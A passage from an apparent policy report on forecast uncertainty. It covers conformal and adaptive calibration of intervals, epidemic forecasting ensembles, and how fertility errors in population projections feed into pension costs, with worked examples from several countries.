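Borrowing errors can be extreme, and the OBR reports that the pandemic produced its largest year-ahead errors for both growth and borrowing. In an invented example with a realistic pattern, a finance ministry has 19 year-ahead borrowing errors, measured as a percentage of GDP and ignoring direction. Sixteen of them run from 0.1 to 1.6 in steps of 0.1, one is 2.2, the 2008 error is 5.0 and the 2020 error is 12.0.

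| Years in the record | Number of errors | Root mean square error | 90% half-width, bell curve | 90% half-width, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither crisis | 17 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 2008 but not 2020 | 18 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| Both crises | 19 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

Under the bell-curve method, the interval is nearly three times as wide when the error record includes both the 2008 and 2020 crises as when it includes neither. Official practice varies. A European Central Bank review (ECB, 2024) compares recent growth errors with an average for 1999 to 2019 that excludes outliers from the financial crisis, so the average leaves out both crises. In 2009, the ECB revised the method behind its published ranges to use a longer record and correct for outliers.

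An interval calculated without crisis years describes only ordinary years. If two years in 19 bring a crisis and their outturns fall outside the interval, a perfectly calibrated 90 per cent interval for the other 17 will contain about 81 per cent of all outturns (0.9 × 17/19). Even an interval that contained every ordinary outturn would reach only 89 per cent. Including crises, however, widens the interval to 5.2 per cent of GDP either side, from which a minister can learn very little about an ordinary year. It seems best to calculate the official interval from every year, and to publish a narrower range beside it, labelled as applying to ordinary years.

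The errors may also be lopsided. The OBR's *PSNB fan charts*, an early note on its ranges for public sector net borrowing, describes replacing a symmetrical range with one that allows more room for high borrowing, because recessions push borrowing up.

Smaller choices, such as the data vintage and the method, also affect the width of a range. CBO's root mean square error for two-year growth is 1.3 percentage points on the latest data and 1.2 on the figures available when each forecast period ended. Its main budget outlook uses a different method from its forecasting record. CBO (2026) gives a two-thirds chance of growth between 0.5 and 3.9 per cent in 2026, a range 3.4 points wide, whereas the one-year error in the 2023 record would give a 2.6-point range. Anyone who publishes a range should therefore state the years, data vintage and method used to calculate it.

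### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no bell curve. It works with any forecaster, including a black box, and in its simplest form it has four steps.

1. Collect m forecasts for periods that the model did not train on, and calculate a *score* for each. The usual score is the absolute error, |outturn − forecast|.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate the rank k = (m + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up to a whole number, where α is the chance of a miss that the ministry will accept.
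4. Add the kth smallest score to the new forecast to get the top of the interval, and subtract it to get the bottom.

With the ministry's 19 errors and a 90 per cent interval, k is (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. The 18th smallest error is 5.0 percentage points. If the system forecasts borrowing of 3 per cent of GDP, the interval therefore runs from a surplus of 2 per cent to a deficit of 8 per cent.

The method assumes that the next error comes from the same source as the past ones and that their order carries no information, which statisticians call *exchangeability*. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest past error. The size of the worst error doesn't affect the width of the conformal interval. If the 2020 error had been 20 per cent of GDP instead of 12, the conformal half-width would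 still be 5.0, but the bell-curve half-width would rise from 5.2 to 8.0.

The rank rule also requires a minimum number of past errors. With eight errors, a 90 per cent interval needs the error ranked 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, rounded up to 9, but there is no ninth error. Only an infinitely wide interval could then guarantee 90 per cent coverage. A 90 per cent interval therefore needs at least 9 past errors, a 95 per cent interval at least 19 and a 99 per cent interval at least 99. With 9 to 18 errors, the 90 per cent half-width is the largest error on record.

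Annual budget data are often inadequate for this correction. An office that made its first five-year forecast in 2010 has about eleven five-year errors by now, which is enough for a 90 per cent interval but not a 95 per cent one. Consecutive forecasts also cover overlapping years, so their errors are far from exchangeable. Lopsided borrowing errors might require treating upward and downward errors separately, which raises the minimum for a 90 per cent interval to 19 errors, because each side is then allowed only a 5 per cent chance of a miss.

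Even when the minimum is met, the interval can be inaccurate. The 90 per cent figure is an average over all the records a ministry might have had, and a lucky run of small errors makes the interval too narrow. With 19 exchangeable errors, the true coverage has about a one in twelve chance of being below 80 per cent.

The same method can correct intervals an AI system has already stated. The score becomes the distance by which the outturn fell outside the interval, or a negative number if it fell inside. If the kth smallest score is +4, staff widen every new interval by 4 at each end, and if it is −4, they narrow it by 4 at each end. Epstein and colleagues used this on the language models whose 99 per cent intervals had contained about 65 per cent of answers. They calculated the correction from 500 estimation puzzles and applied it to another 500. Coverage came close to the stated level for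 every model, and GPT-4o mini's interval score at 99 per cent fell from 238 to 109. But both sets of puzzles came from the same collection, so they were about as exchangeable as data can be, which is rarely true of a ministry's past and future data.

### When conditions change

A *structural break* is a lasting change in how an economy or an epidemic behaves. After a break, the guarantee no longer holds because new errors don't come from the same source as the old ones. In simulations, Oancea (2026), *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals*, found that 90 per cent intervals based on a fixed record of errors contained the outcome 89.8 per cent of the time when nothing changed, and 52.3 per cent of the time after an abrupt break.

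Adaptive versions change the target after every outturn. If αₜ is the chance of a miss that the system currently aims for, the next one is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ sets the size of the steps. Take α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05. A miss lowers the working figure from 0.10 to 0.055, so the next interval aims for 94.5 per cent coverage. Each hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits undo one miss.

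Over a long enough run, this forces the average miss rate towards 10 per cent whatever the data, but the bound Oancea gives allows the rate to differ from its target by up to 22 / T after T forecasts at this step size. Guaranteeing coverage within five percentage points of 90 per cent would therefore take 440 forecasts, or nearly 37 years of monthly ones. Coverage usually settles much faster than this worst case. With short records, the intervals can also widen abruptly. For the ministry with 19 errors on record, one miss would widen the next interval to the largest of them, 12 per cent of GDP, and a second miss straight after would make the following interval infinite.

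Oancea tested seven versions of conformal prediction on 48 real series, of which 28 cover European inflation, 13 cover US economic and energy data, and seven cover daily financial data. Every version used the same central forecasts, so only the intervals differed. The "fully adaptive" method runs the rule above at several step sizes and gives more weight to those that have worked best. The "strongly adaptive" method runs many copies that start at different times, so it can react quickly. Oancea's own method uses an adaptive target and gives extra weight to past errors from recent periods and from periods that resemble the present.

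| Method | Average coverage of 90% intervals | Lowest coverage on any series | Series below 80% | Average rank on interval score (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly adaptive | 86.8% | 75.0% | 5 | 2.19 |
| Fully adaptive | 88.3% | 80.8% | 0 | 2.73 |
| Oancea's method | 89.0% | 80.7% | 0 | 3.10 |
| Basic adaptive rule | 88.4% | 79.5% | 1 | 4.38 |
| Control-system rule | 82.5% | 65.5% | 20 | 4.52 |
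| Recent errors only | 84.1% | 65.5% | 16 | 5.52 |
| Fixed record | 78.1% | 52.4% | 22 | 5.56 |

The strongly adaptive method had the best interval score because its intervals were about a fifth narrower than Oancea's, but its coverage fell below 85 per cent on 20 of the 48 series, compared with ten for Oancea's method. A trader who cares about average cost might reasonably choose the narrower intervals, but a government body that promises 90 per cent coverage to users for whom errors have very different consequences should accept the wider ones.

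It need not choose the most complicated method, though. The fully adaptive method was nearly as well calibrated as Oancea's, and the difference was not statistically significant. When Oancea removed the adaptive target from the new method, its average distance from 90 per cent coverage rose from 2.6 to 5.1 points, whereas removing the weights for similar periods made almost no difference. Those weights may help at a turning point. During the 2021–23 surge in inflation, Oancea's method widened its intervals for Germany and Romania sooner than the fully adaptive method, which reacts only after an outcome falls outside its interval. The evidence is weaker than the number of series suggests, because 28 of the 48 are inflation series that all went through the same surge.

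Calibration is harder at longer horizons. Twelve steps ahead, coverage fell to 84.2 per cent for Oancea's method, 82.2 for the fully adaptive one and 78.6 for the strongly adaptive one. The two methods without an adaptive target, the fixed record and the recent errors, had the best interval scores at that horizon, because the others were correcting for misses that were almost a year old. Oancea's method also produced infinite intervals for up to 17 per cent of forecasts on one series.

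An adaptive method is a sensible default for a monthly tax forecast. For a forecast five years ahead, the first correction would come only after five years, so a ministry would do better to base its intervals on the longest reliable record of past errors it can assemble.

### Combining models

Epidemic forecasters mostly rely on ensembles. The CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* describes an ensemble for the US flu hub, FluSight, that takes the median of the contributed forecasts at each quantile. If five models put the 95th percentile of next week's admissions at 150, 160, 170, 180 and 400, the ensemble's 95th percentile is 170, whereas the mean would be 212. The median limits the effect of one extreme forecast, but it also ignores the fifth model when that model alone predicts a real surge.

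Averaging quantiles can also hide disagreement between models. If one model gives a 90 per cent interval of 90 to 110 and another gives 130 to 150, averaging the ends gives 110 to 130. This interval is as narrow as the originals and covers a range where both models make an outturn unlikely. Mixing the two distributions with equal weight instead gives an interval of about 92 to 148 if both are bell curves. When models disagree about the cause of an epidemic or the direction of policy, the mixture is the better summary because it reflects that disagreement.

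Ensembles rely on models making different mistakes, so that some of the errors cancel. The US record suggests that this usually works for accuracy. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* covers ten seasons between 2014 and 2025, in which statistical models generally beat machine-learning and mechanistic ones (which simulate transmission) when the target was doctor visits for flu-like illness. No type had a consistent lead once the target became hospital admissions. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate. A health ministry could not have known in advance which model to pick, and with the ensemble it did not have to choose. In 2023–24 the ensemble beat 27 of the 28 models in the CDC's comparison, and nine of the 28 did not beat the baseline.

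The ensemble's 95 per cent intervals contained over 90 per cent of outcomes in 2023–24, up from 81 per cent the season before. But coverage was lowest in the week of the peak, and the national 50 per cent intervals missed both the rise in November and the fall in January. All the models use the same late and incomplete hospital reports, so they tend to be wrong together when forecasts matter most. Delphi's *Season Summary 2025* (2025), from a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, found that most teams' 95 per cent intervals were too narrow, and an ensemble of overconfident models will often be overconfident too.

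The EU's disease agency, the ECDC, launched the RespiCast hub in 2023. It collects forecasts one to four weeks ahead from independent teams and combines them into an ensemble. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) covers flu-like illness and acute respiratory infection in 26 countries over two winters. The ensemble beat both the baseline and the individual models in most countries and weeks. Its intervals were fairly reliable but tended to be too narrow, especially in certain countries. Its relative performance dipped in some weeks, probably partly because fewer teams submitted forecasts.

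Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting*, combined ten models to forecast three American COVID-19 waves, giving more weight to those with good recent scores. The best versions had lower weighted interval scores than a plain average, but average coverage of the 95 per cent intervals was still below 95 per cent, and in several settings the plain average was competitive. The test also used finalised case counts, which make a method that learns from last week's scores look better than it would in real time, when recent counts are still being revised. A plain median with a conformal correction based on the ensemble's past errors seems a better starting point for a ministry than elaborate weights.

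### Intervals that are too wide

Forecast intervals can also be too wide. In the winter of 2025 New Zealand ran its first national programme of model-based forecasts for respiratory disease. Plank, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand*, checked forecasts up to 28 days ahead from 20 weekly starting dates. For daily flu admissions at four Auckland hospitals, the 95 per cent intervals contained 99.6 per cent of the data. Roughly two of 560 daily counts fell outside the intervals, compared with about 28 for a calibrated forecast.

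Some of the excess coverage is unavoidable. When admissions are so low that the interval starts at zero, counts can miss it only by being too high, so coverage should be about 97.5 per cent. This could account for most of the RSV result of 98.2 per cent, because those intervals almost always included zero. It does not fully explain the flu figure, and Plank and colleagues call their model "overly conservative". They had set the parameters that control its spread by hand, using values that looked right against past data.

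If forecast errors followed a bell curve, a 95 per cent interval that contained 99.6 per cent of outturns would be about 1.5 times as wide as it should be. A hospital that staffed for the top of the range would prepare for a surge 50 per cent larger than necessary every week of the winter. The extra width also worsens the forecast's score. Flu had the worst score of the four series forecast, partly because of this extra width and partly because its daily counts were small and noisy.

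A conformal correction would have narrowed these intervals at a bad time. A new flu strain, subclade K, reached New Zealand around August and kept admissions unusually high into November and December, after the regular forecasts had ended. Nothing in the errors from May to September indicated that this would happen. A ministry should therefore widen an interval that is clearly too narrow straight away, but wait for at least one complete season, including a surge, before narrowing one that looks too wide.

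### When staff change the interval

Officials rarely publish an AI system's forecast unchanged, and changing it invalidates any interval correction based on the system's own errors. The interval may then be too narrow or too wide, and nobody can tell which from the system's record alone. Suppose a system's errors in forecasting borrowing have a standard deviation of £12 billion, so its 90 per cent interval extends £19.7 billion either side of the central forecast. Staff then use their judgement to move the central forecast but keep the interval's width. If their changes have a standard deviation of £9 billion and contain no useful information, the standard deviation of the errors grows to £15 billion and coverage drops to 81 per cent. If the changes are well informed and cut it to £10 billion, coverage rises to 95 per cent.

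The remedy is to treat the system and the staff as one forecaster. Staff calculate the scores from the errors of the published figures and log their changes in the forecast record. Until there are enough of these errors to set the interval width, staff should be free to widen an interval for a reason not reflected in the system's data, such as a strike at the tax office, but should not narrow one on judgement alone.

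Changing which models are in an ensemble is also a human adjustment. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* reports that forecasters dropped one RSV model early in the season because they doubted its credibility. Delphi changed the mix of models behind its own submission several times in one season. These changes may have been right, but errors from before each one are a weaker guide to the forecasts that followed.

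Staff can also leave the AI system's interval unchanged and put their own forecast beside it. An ECB article, reposted by the transatlantic business chamber EACCNY, does this for core inflation, which excludes volatile prices such as energy. It plots the staff projection against the range between the 16th and 84th percentiles from a quantile regression forest, a machine-learning model. A staff projection near the bottom of that range suggests that inflation is more likely to come in above the projection than below it. This keeps the two forecasts on separate records and shows any disagreement before the actual figure is known.

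### Shocks outside the record

Before 2020, the largest error in the invented ministry's record was 5.0 per cent of GDP. A finite conformal interval cannot extend beyond the largest past error, so it would have missed the 2020 error of 12.0 by at least seven points. The bell curve extends beyond the record, but its probabilities there come from the shape of the curve and not from evidence. With a root mean square error of 1.6, it would have given an error of 12 a probability of practically zero. An adaptive method would have widened the interval the following year, and an ensemble would have helped only if one of its models had allowed for a pandemic.

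Using a longer history of economic shocks helps a little. The OBR's *Evaluating forecast uncertainty with stochastic simulations* proposes drawing thousands of random shocks from past economic data instead of from the office's own forecast errors, partly because the data cover a longer and perhaps more representative period. The OBR's *Using stochastic simulations to produce fan charts* found that this gave somewhat wider ranges, particularly in the near term. The 80 per cent interval for public debt widened from 26 per cent of GDP in 2022-23 to 92 per cent in 2026-27. But these simulations can only recombine shocks that have already happened.

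Ciccarelli, Darracq Pariès and colleagues point out in their ECB article *Exploring an uncertain future with the help of scenarios* (2025) that a crisis can change the structure of an economy, so that patterns in the old data no longer apply. The ECB therefore adds scenarios to its projections. A ministry can do something similar with little extra work by stating the largest error in its record next to each interval and planning how it would borrow, or staff its hospitals, if the next error were twice as large.

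## Population projections, where the outcome takes decades to arrive

A government that sets pension contributions from a projection of the population in 2070 will wait more than forty years to find out how accurate it was. Some parts of a projection can be checked much sooner than others, and the way demographers build it shows which ones.

### How a projection is built

Nearly all official projections use the *cohort-component method*, which moves each age group forward in time and adds births and migrants. Raftery, Alkema and Gerland (2014), in *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations*, set out a simple version for women only, in five-year age groups and five-year steps:

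women in the next age group, five years on = S × n + m

girls aged 0 to 4, five years on = Σ (B × n) + m, summed over the age groups.

Here n is the number of women in an age group now, S is the share who survive the next five years, and m is net migration into the group. B is the number of daughters born per woman during the period who are alive at the end of it. If a country has 1,000,000 women aged 30 to 34, 99.5 per cent of them survive and 10,000 more arrive than leave, it will have 1,005,000 women aged 35 to 39 five years later.

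The arithmetic of a population projection is exact if the rates are right, so most of the uncertainty is about future births, deaths and migration. An error in fertility compounds over generations. If fertility settles 10 per cent below the projected level, births are 10 per cent too low for the first 25 years or so, because the mothers have already been born. After that there are 10 per cent fewer mothers as well, so births are 19 per cent below the projection (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), and a generation later they are 27 per cent below.

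Uncertainty about deaths also grows with time, but more slowly. *Probabilistic mortality forecasting with varying age-specific survival improvements* describes a model that forecast British women's life expectancy from 1991 onwards. Its 80 per cent interval ran from 79 to 82 years for 2000 and from 80 to 86 for 2011, so its width doubled in about a decade.

### South Korea's births

South Korea's statistics agency has repeatedly misjudged fertility, both overestimating and underestimating it. The fertility rate is the number of children an average woman would have if the current year's birth rates applied throughout her life.

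| Projection | What the agency projected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2060 round | 450,000 births in 2022 (low variant 320,000) | 249,000 |
| 2015–2065 round | 411,000 births in 2022 (low variant 351,000) | 249,000 |
| 2019 round | 292,000 births in 2020; fertility to reach its lowest point, 0.86, in 2021 | 272,000 births; fertility of 0.78 in 2022 |
| 2021 round | Lowest fertility of 0.70 in 2024 | Lowest fertility of 0.72 in 2023 |
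| 2023 round | 220,000 births and fertility of 0.65 in 2025 | 254,300 births and fertility of 0.80 |

Asia Business Daily's *South Korea's Low Birthrate and Aging Speed, Overwhelming Among OECD Countries* gives the projected births for 2022, and Yi's *Fertility rate rises back to 0.8* (2026) gives the number recorded. In its second round of projections, made with five more years of data, the agency cut its central figure but raised its low variant, narrowing the gap between them from 130,000 births to 60,000. Recorded births were 71,000 below the first low variant and 102,000 below the second.

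South Korea's parliamentary budget office pointed out in October 2023 that every one of the agency's projections had included a rebound in fertility, and that actual fertility had fallen short of them since 2015, according to Asia Business Daily's *Country with Birth Rate '0.7'*. The budget office itself assumed no recovery. That December, the agency moved its expected low point for fertility from 2024 to 2025, The Japan Times (2023) reported.

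The decline had already ended, with fertility rising in 2024 and again in 2025 and reaching 0.90 in the third quarter of 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026), the country recorded 218,896 births in the first nine months of 2026, almost as many as the agency had projected for the whole of 2025. The 2021 projection, which had looked too hopeful, was closer than the one that replaced it. Correcting for a long run of errors in one direction is sensible, but a forecaster who moves the central projection without widening the interval can end up wrong in the other direction.

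The agency projected the number of older people far more accurately. In the 2010–2060 round it projected that 17.2 per cent of the population would be 65 or over in 2022, and the actual figure was 17.4 per cent. Everyone in that group was alive when the agency made the projection, so it needed to estimate only survival rates and a little migration. A projection made in 2026 can therefore estimate the number of pensioners in 2060 fairly well, but it will estimate the number of workers supporting them much less reliably.

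### Migration, and the world total

Migration projections can become inaccurate faster than projections of births or deaths. The IFS found that the ONS's projections included 170,000 too few migrants a year. Over ten years, an error of that size would leave 1.7 million people out of a UK projection, about one in forty of the population, before counting any children they had. Wars and visa rules can change migration within months, and demographers can't predict from past data which rules a future government will choose.

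For the world as a whole, migration cancels out and fertility matters most. In the mid-2010s, the UN projected a population of 11.2 billion in 2100, with a 95 per cent interval of 9.5 to 13.2 billion. By 2020 its central figure was 10.9 billion, and a rival model from the IHME, the institute behind the early COVID-19 death forecasts, projected about 2 billion fewer (Asharq Al-Awsat, *World Population in 2100 Could be 2 Billion Below UN Projections*). The UN's 2024 edition projects a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s and 10.2 billion at the end of the century (AP, *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion*).

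It is too early to know whether the projection was wrong, because 2100 is more than seventy years away, but revisions to it are also evidence. An interval of 9.5 to 13.2 billion implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 billion if the errors follow a bell curve. Within a decade, the central figure moved by about one standard deviation of the uncertainty for the entire century. That suggests the original interval was too narrow, but doesn't prove it. Large early revisions are expected, because surprises about fertility early in the century affect the total for 2100 more than later ones do.

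### How the UN attaches probabilities

Until 2014 the UN published a medium projection with high and low variants. In 2014 it released its first official probabilistic projections, and it has included them in its main publication since 2015. Raftery and colleagues describe the method behind them.

1. For each country, the model fits a curve showing how quickly fertility falls. The fall is slow at first, fastest about halfway down, and slow again near two children per woman.
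2. The curve has five parameters, and most countries have at most 12 five-year observations to estimate them from. The model therefore assumes that every country's parameters come from one worldwide distribution. A country with a short or erratic record gets a curve closer to the typical one, which is how other countries' histories inform its forecast.
3. After a country's decline has ended, a second equation takes over. It draws fertility back towards a long-run average, with a random shock in each period.
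4. The computer draws 2,000 random fertility paths to 2100 for each country, and 2,000 paths for life expectancy.
5. It converts each path into birth and death rates by age and runs the cohort-component arithmetic on it. The middle 80 per cent of the resulting populations form the 80 per cent interval. For Egypt in 2100 that interval was 96 to 184 million.

In this version every path used the same migration assumptions, so the intervals left out one of the largest sources of error for countries such as the UK. Auditors of a probabilistic projection should check which components the forecasters allowed to vary.

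The equation in step 3 also deserves a close look. In the 2014 version it was

next fertility = 2.1 + 0.89 × (current fertility − 2.1) + shock,

where each step is five years and the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.10. It has the same form as the equation that Castle, Hendry and Martinez used to explain the OBR's productivity errors. A country with a fertility rate of 1.5 would, on these figures, be expected to reach about 1.77 after 25 years, with an 80 per cent interval of 1.53 to 2.00. The chance of its still being at 1.5 or below would be only about 7 per cent. If fertility in rich countries has no tendency to return to 2.1, the interval will be in the wrong place however carefully anyone simulates it. Later versions estimate a separate long-run average for each country, which helps, though few countries have been in this phase for long.

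### How the intervals did on later data

The developers fitted the model to data for 1950 to 1990, projected the next twenty years in 159 countries and found the intervals reasonably well calibrated. Liu and Raftery (2018), in *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections*, found poorer calibration when they fitted the UN's fertility model to data from before 2005 and checked it against 402 values, covering the two five-year periods to 2015 in 201 countries and territories. The 80 per cent intervals contained 74.0 per cent of outcomes and the 95 per cent intervals 86.7 per cent, so the wider intervals missed more than two and a half times as often as they should have. The central forecasts were off by 0.25 children on average.

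Liu and Raftery attribute this to the model treating past fertility as known. About 120 of the world's 200 or so countries have no long record of registering births, so demographers estimate their past fertility from censuses and surveys. For Nigeria, Liu and Raftery put the typical error at 0.40 children for the best type of survey estimate and 1.36 for the worst. A forecast that treats an uncertain starting figure as certain will be too narrow from the first year. When Liu and Raftery added this uncertainty to the model, coverage rose to 79.6 and 94.5 per cent.

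That is close to perfect, but two things limit how far it applies. It is a backtest by people who knew how fertility had moved during the test period, although they used the UN's 2008 estimates of the past instead of later, better ones. And the correction hardly changes the intervals for countries with good birth records. South Korea counts its births very accurately, and the difficulty there was predicting how many children couples would decide to have.

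### High, medium and low

Many statistics offices still express uncertainty through variants. The UN's traditional high variant added half a child to every country's fertility rate in every future period, and its low variant subtracted half a child. Like the ONS's variants, these have no stated probability, and the chance that the outcome falls within their range differs from one projected quantity to another.

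The range between low and high variants can be too wide for a total population many years ahead. *Can We Rely on Projections of the Immigrant Population?*, a study of Norway, simulated 3,000 futures and found an 80 per cent interval of 5.50 to 6.77 million people in 2060. The official low and high variants ran from 5.18 to 7.09 million, a range about 50 per cent wider. The high variant assumes that fertility, life expectancy and migration are all high in every year, whereas in the simulations a year of high fertility can be followed by a year of low fertility.

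High and low variants can give a range that is far too narrow for an age ratio. South Korea's variants put the over-65 share for 2022 between 17.1 and 17.3 per cent, and the actual share fell outside that range even though the projection's error was modest. The range was probably so narrow because the high variant combined more births, which lower the share, with longer lives, which raise it. Pension actuaries care more about the ratio of pensioners to workers than about the total population, so a narrow range for the ratio does more harm than a wide range for the total.

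### Neural networks and death rates

Most machine-learning work on population has been about mortality, where researchers compare new models with one from 1992 by Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter. The Lee–Carter model is

log(death rate at age x in year t) = a(x) + b(x) × k(t) + error,

where a(x) is the average level for that age, k(t) is a single index of mortality in that year and b(x) is how strongly the age group responds to the index. To forecast, a demographer extends k(t) by its average past change and adds random shocks. One index drives every age, and the usual intervals leave out much of the other uncertainty, so they have an old reputation for being too narrow, which *Stochastic mortality forecasts for Bangladesh* repeats.

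Several studies of neural models report coverage. *Deepening Lee-Carter for longevity projections with uncertainty estimation* (2021) evaluated a neural version of the Lee-Carter model by the coverage and average width of its intervals. *Calibrating the Lee-Carter and the Poisson Lee-Carter models via Neural Networks* (2021) used a network to fit the model to many populations at once, but kept the original forecasting step so that it could still produce intervals. "Calibrating" in that title means estimating parameters.

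The most direct comparison is *Climate-Driven Mortality Forecasting Using Deep Learning* (2026), which used neural networks to model what Lee–Carter leaves unexplained in regional death rates. It trained them on data from 1990 to 2014 and tested 90 per cent intervals on 2015 to 2019. The intervals averaged 0.0084 wide for the Lee–Carter baseline, and 0.0333 and 0.0285 for the two networks. The networks' intervals contained slightly more than 90 per cent of outcomes, while the baseline's were so narrow that they left almost no room for mortality to vary.

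The new intervals combine uncertainty about the Lee–Carter parameters, the trend and the remainder, which a statistician could do without a neural network. *A penalized distributed lag non-linear Lee-Carter framework for regional weekly mortality forecasting* (2025) did something similar with conventional statistics, and its 95 per cent intervals had coverage close to 95 per cent over the same five years. So the evidence favours modelling more sources of uncertainty, but it doesn't yet favour neural networks in particular. Both tests stop in 2019, just before the pandemic, so a ministry considering such a model should ask for the 2020 and 2021 coverage of a version fitted only to earlier data.

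In backtests, the neural network described earlier kept the coverage of its fertility forecasts near 80 per cent in countries with very low fertility. That is encouraging, but the upturn in South Korea's fertility since 2023 would be a harder test.

### Checking a projection before 2060

An evaluator can't wait for the final outturn, but can check the model on held-out years and the projection on its early ones.

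| When | What to check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | Fit the model to data up to, say, 1995 and score the next 10, 20 and 30 years | Intervals that are much too narrow at long horizons |
| After one year | Births, deaths and net migration, each against its own interval | A wrong starting level, such as the 20,000 births by which South Korea's 2019 round overshot 2020 |
| After five years | Fertility rates and death rates by age | A wrong trend |
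| At each new edition | The new central path against the old interval | Revisions that are too large, or that keep going the same way |

The held-out test needs the same protection against leakage as any other backtest. If forecasters use the held-out years to choose between models, they need a separate period for the test. This applies to *Future life expectancy in 35 industrialised countries*, which combines several models and gives more weight to those that best predicted withheld data.

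The short-term checks need to cover each component because a large error in one may hardly affect the total population. South Korea had about 34,000 more births in 2025 than the agency projected, an error of 16 per cent in births but of less than 0.1 per cent in a population of nearly 52 million. In *Probabilistic Population Projections for Countries with Generalized HIV/AIDS Epidemics* (2016), all but one country's population was inside the 80 per cent interval after five years, a coverage of 97 per cent. Total population is easy to project over five years because most people counted at the end were there at the start, so this result is weak evidence of how the model would do over fifty.

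Scoring rates is also better than scoring counts. KIHASA, a Korean state research institute, attributes part of the recent rise in births to growth in the number of women aged 30 to 34. The agency could count those women decades ago, so it was really forecasting how many children they would have, which only the fertility rate tests.

Early checks can expose a bad projection soon enough for a government to change it before contribution rates based on it have been in force for a generation. They can't settle everything, though. South Korea's 2021 projections would have looked sound on fertility after three years, but nobody knows whether their path to 2070 is accurate.

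### Why 200 countries are not 200 tests

A backtest on 201 countries provides fewer than 201 independent tests, because fertility has fallen in many countries at once and a pandemic raises deaths nearly everywhere. The UN's model also draws every country's curve from the same worldwide distribution, so an error in that distribution affects them all.

With the correction used earlier for pooled epidemic forecasts, and an illustrative correlation of 0.1 between countries' misses, 201 countries provide about as much evidence as ten independent results. Adding more countries barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent results can't exceed one divided by the correlation, which is ten. With ten independent results, a forecaster with perfect 95 per cent intervals would have at least one miss about 40 per cent of the time, so Liu and Raftery's 86.7 per cent is weaker evidence of overconfidence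 than it would be if their 402 values were independent. Their 94.5 per cent is likewise weak evidence that the improved intervals are right. The better argument for their correction is that it accounts for a known error.

Correlation between regions' errors matters for the forecast as well as for the test. *Probabilistic projection of subnational total fertility rates* scored regional fertility forecasts in 47 countries region by region, and then scored the average across each country's regions. A model can pass the first test and fail the second. In a country with 20 regions whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, a model that gets every region's interval right but assumes the regions are independent will give a national interval less than a third as wide as it should be. Its 80 per cent national intervals will contain the actual figure only about 31 per cent of the time. A ministry that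 needs a national figure should require a test at national level.

Getting more independent evidence mainly means waiting, and reliable birth records for most countries go back only a few decades. A calibration requirement for thirty-year projections can therefore reasonably demand that the intervals aren't grossly wrong, but not proof of 90 per cent coverage.

### From a birth rate to a pension bill

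In June 2026 the actuaries of the US Social Security system, which pays state pensions, cut their assumption for long-run fertility from 1.90 children per woman to 1.75. This eventually lowers projected births by about 8 per cent. The children no longer expected would have started work in the 2040s and paid contributions into the 2090s. Nearly everyone who will draw a pension in the next forty years is already alive, so the projection now has fewer workers paying for the same pensions.

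The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Actuarial Status* (2026) puts the cost of the fertility updates at 0.35 per cent of taxable payroll, averaged over 75 years. That is more than half of the increase in the 75-year shortfall, which rose from 3.82 to 4.42 per cent. The date at which the combined trust funds run out stayed at 2034, because the updates have very little effect in the near term. That date has been between 2033 and 2035 in every report for 15 years, so someone who followed only the date would not see that the long-run assumptions are changing. Some experts think even the assumed fertility rate of 1.75 children per woman is too high, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security outlook dimmed by still-optimistic fertility projections* (2026).

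South Korea is a starker example of this mechanism. Its 2023 pension projection estimated the contribution rate needed for each year's workers to pay for that year's pensions. Asia Business Daily's *National Pension Financial Projection Committee, Financial Projection Results* gives these rates for two fertility paths.

| Year | Central fertility path | Ultra-low path (0.98 children) | Difference |
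|---|---|---|---|
| 2060 | 29.8% of wages | 34.3% | 4.5 points |
| 2070 | 33.4% | 42.0% | 8.6 points |
| 2093 | 29.7% | 42.1% | 12.4 points |

In 2060 the ultra-low fertility path has 108.5 people aged 65 and over for every 100 aged 18 to 64, against 94.2 on the central path. Both this ratio and the contribution rate are 15 per cent higher on the ultra-low path. By 2093 the difference in combined employee and employer contributions for someone earning 3 million won a month is 372,000 won a month. The fertility rate in 2025 was 0.80, still below the path that the committee labelled ultra-low.

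The US system also publishes variants. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) projects that the retirement and survivors' programme will cost 11.76 per cent of payroll in 2100 on low-cost assumptions and 29.85 per cent on high-cost ones. The actuaries also run stochastic projections, and an auditor can test only those.

An office that can't run thousands of simulations can still make a rough conversion. If a difference of 0.15 children per woman changes the cost by 0.35 per cent of payroll, each tenth of a child changes it by about 0.23 per cent. The 2014 UN equation gives an 80 per cent interval of about 0.23 children either side of the central path after 25 years, or roughly half a per cent of payroll in either direction. This is a minimum, because it leaves out migration, mortality, wages and the chance that the equation is wrong. Publishing it beside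 the central cost would at least show a finance minister how much the pension bill depends on how many children people now in primary school will have.

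## Reporting errors after the outcome is known

Several official forecasters already publish comparisons of their past forecasts with the outcomes. A ministry that adopts an AI system can copy much of what they do, especially how they trace a large error to its causes. Their practice is less useful for assessing calibration, because they usually compare the outcome with the central forecast and don't score the published range.

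### Legal duties

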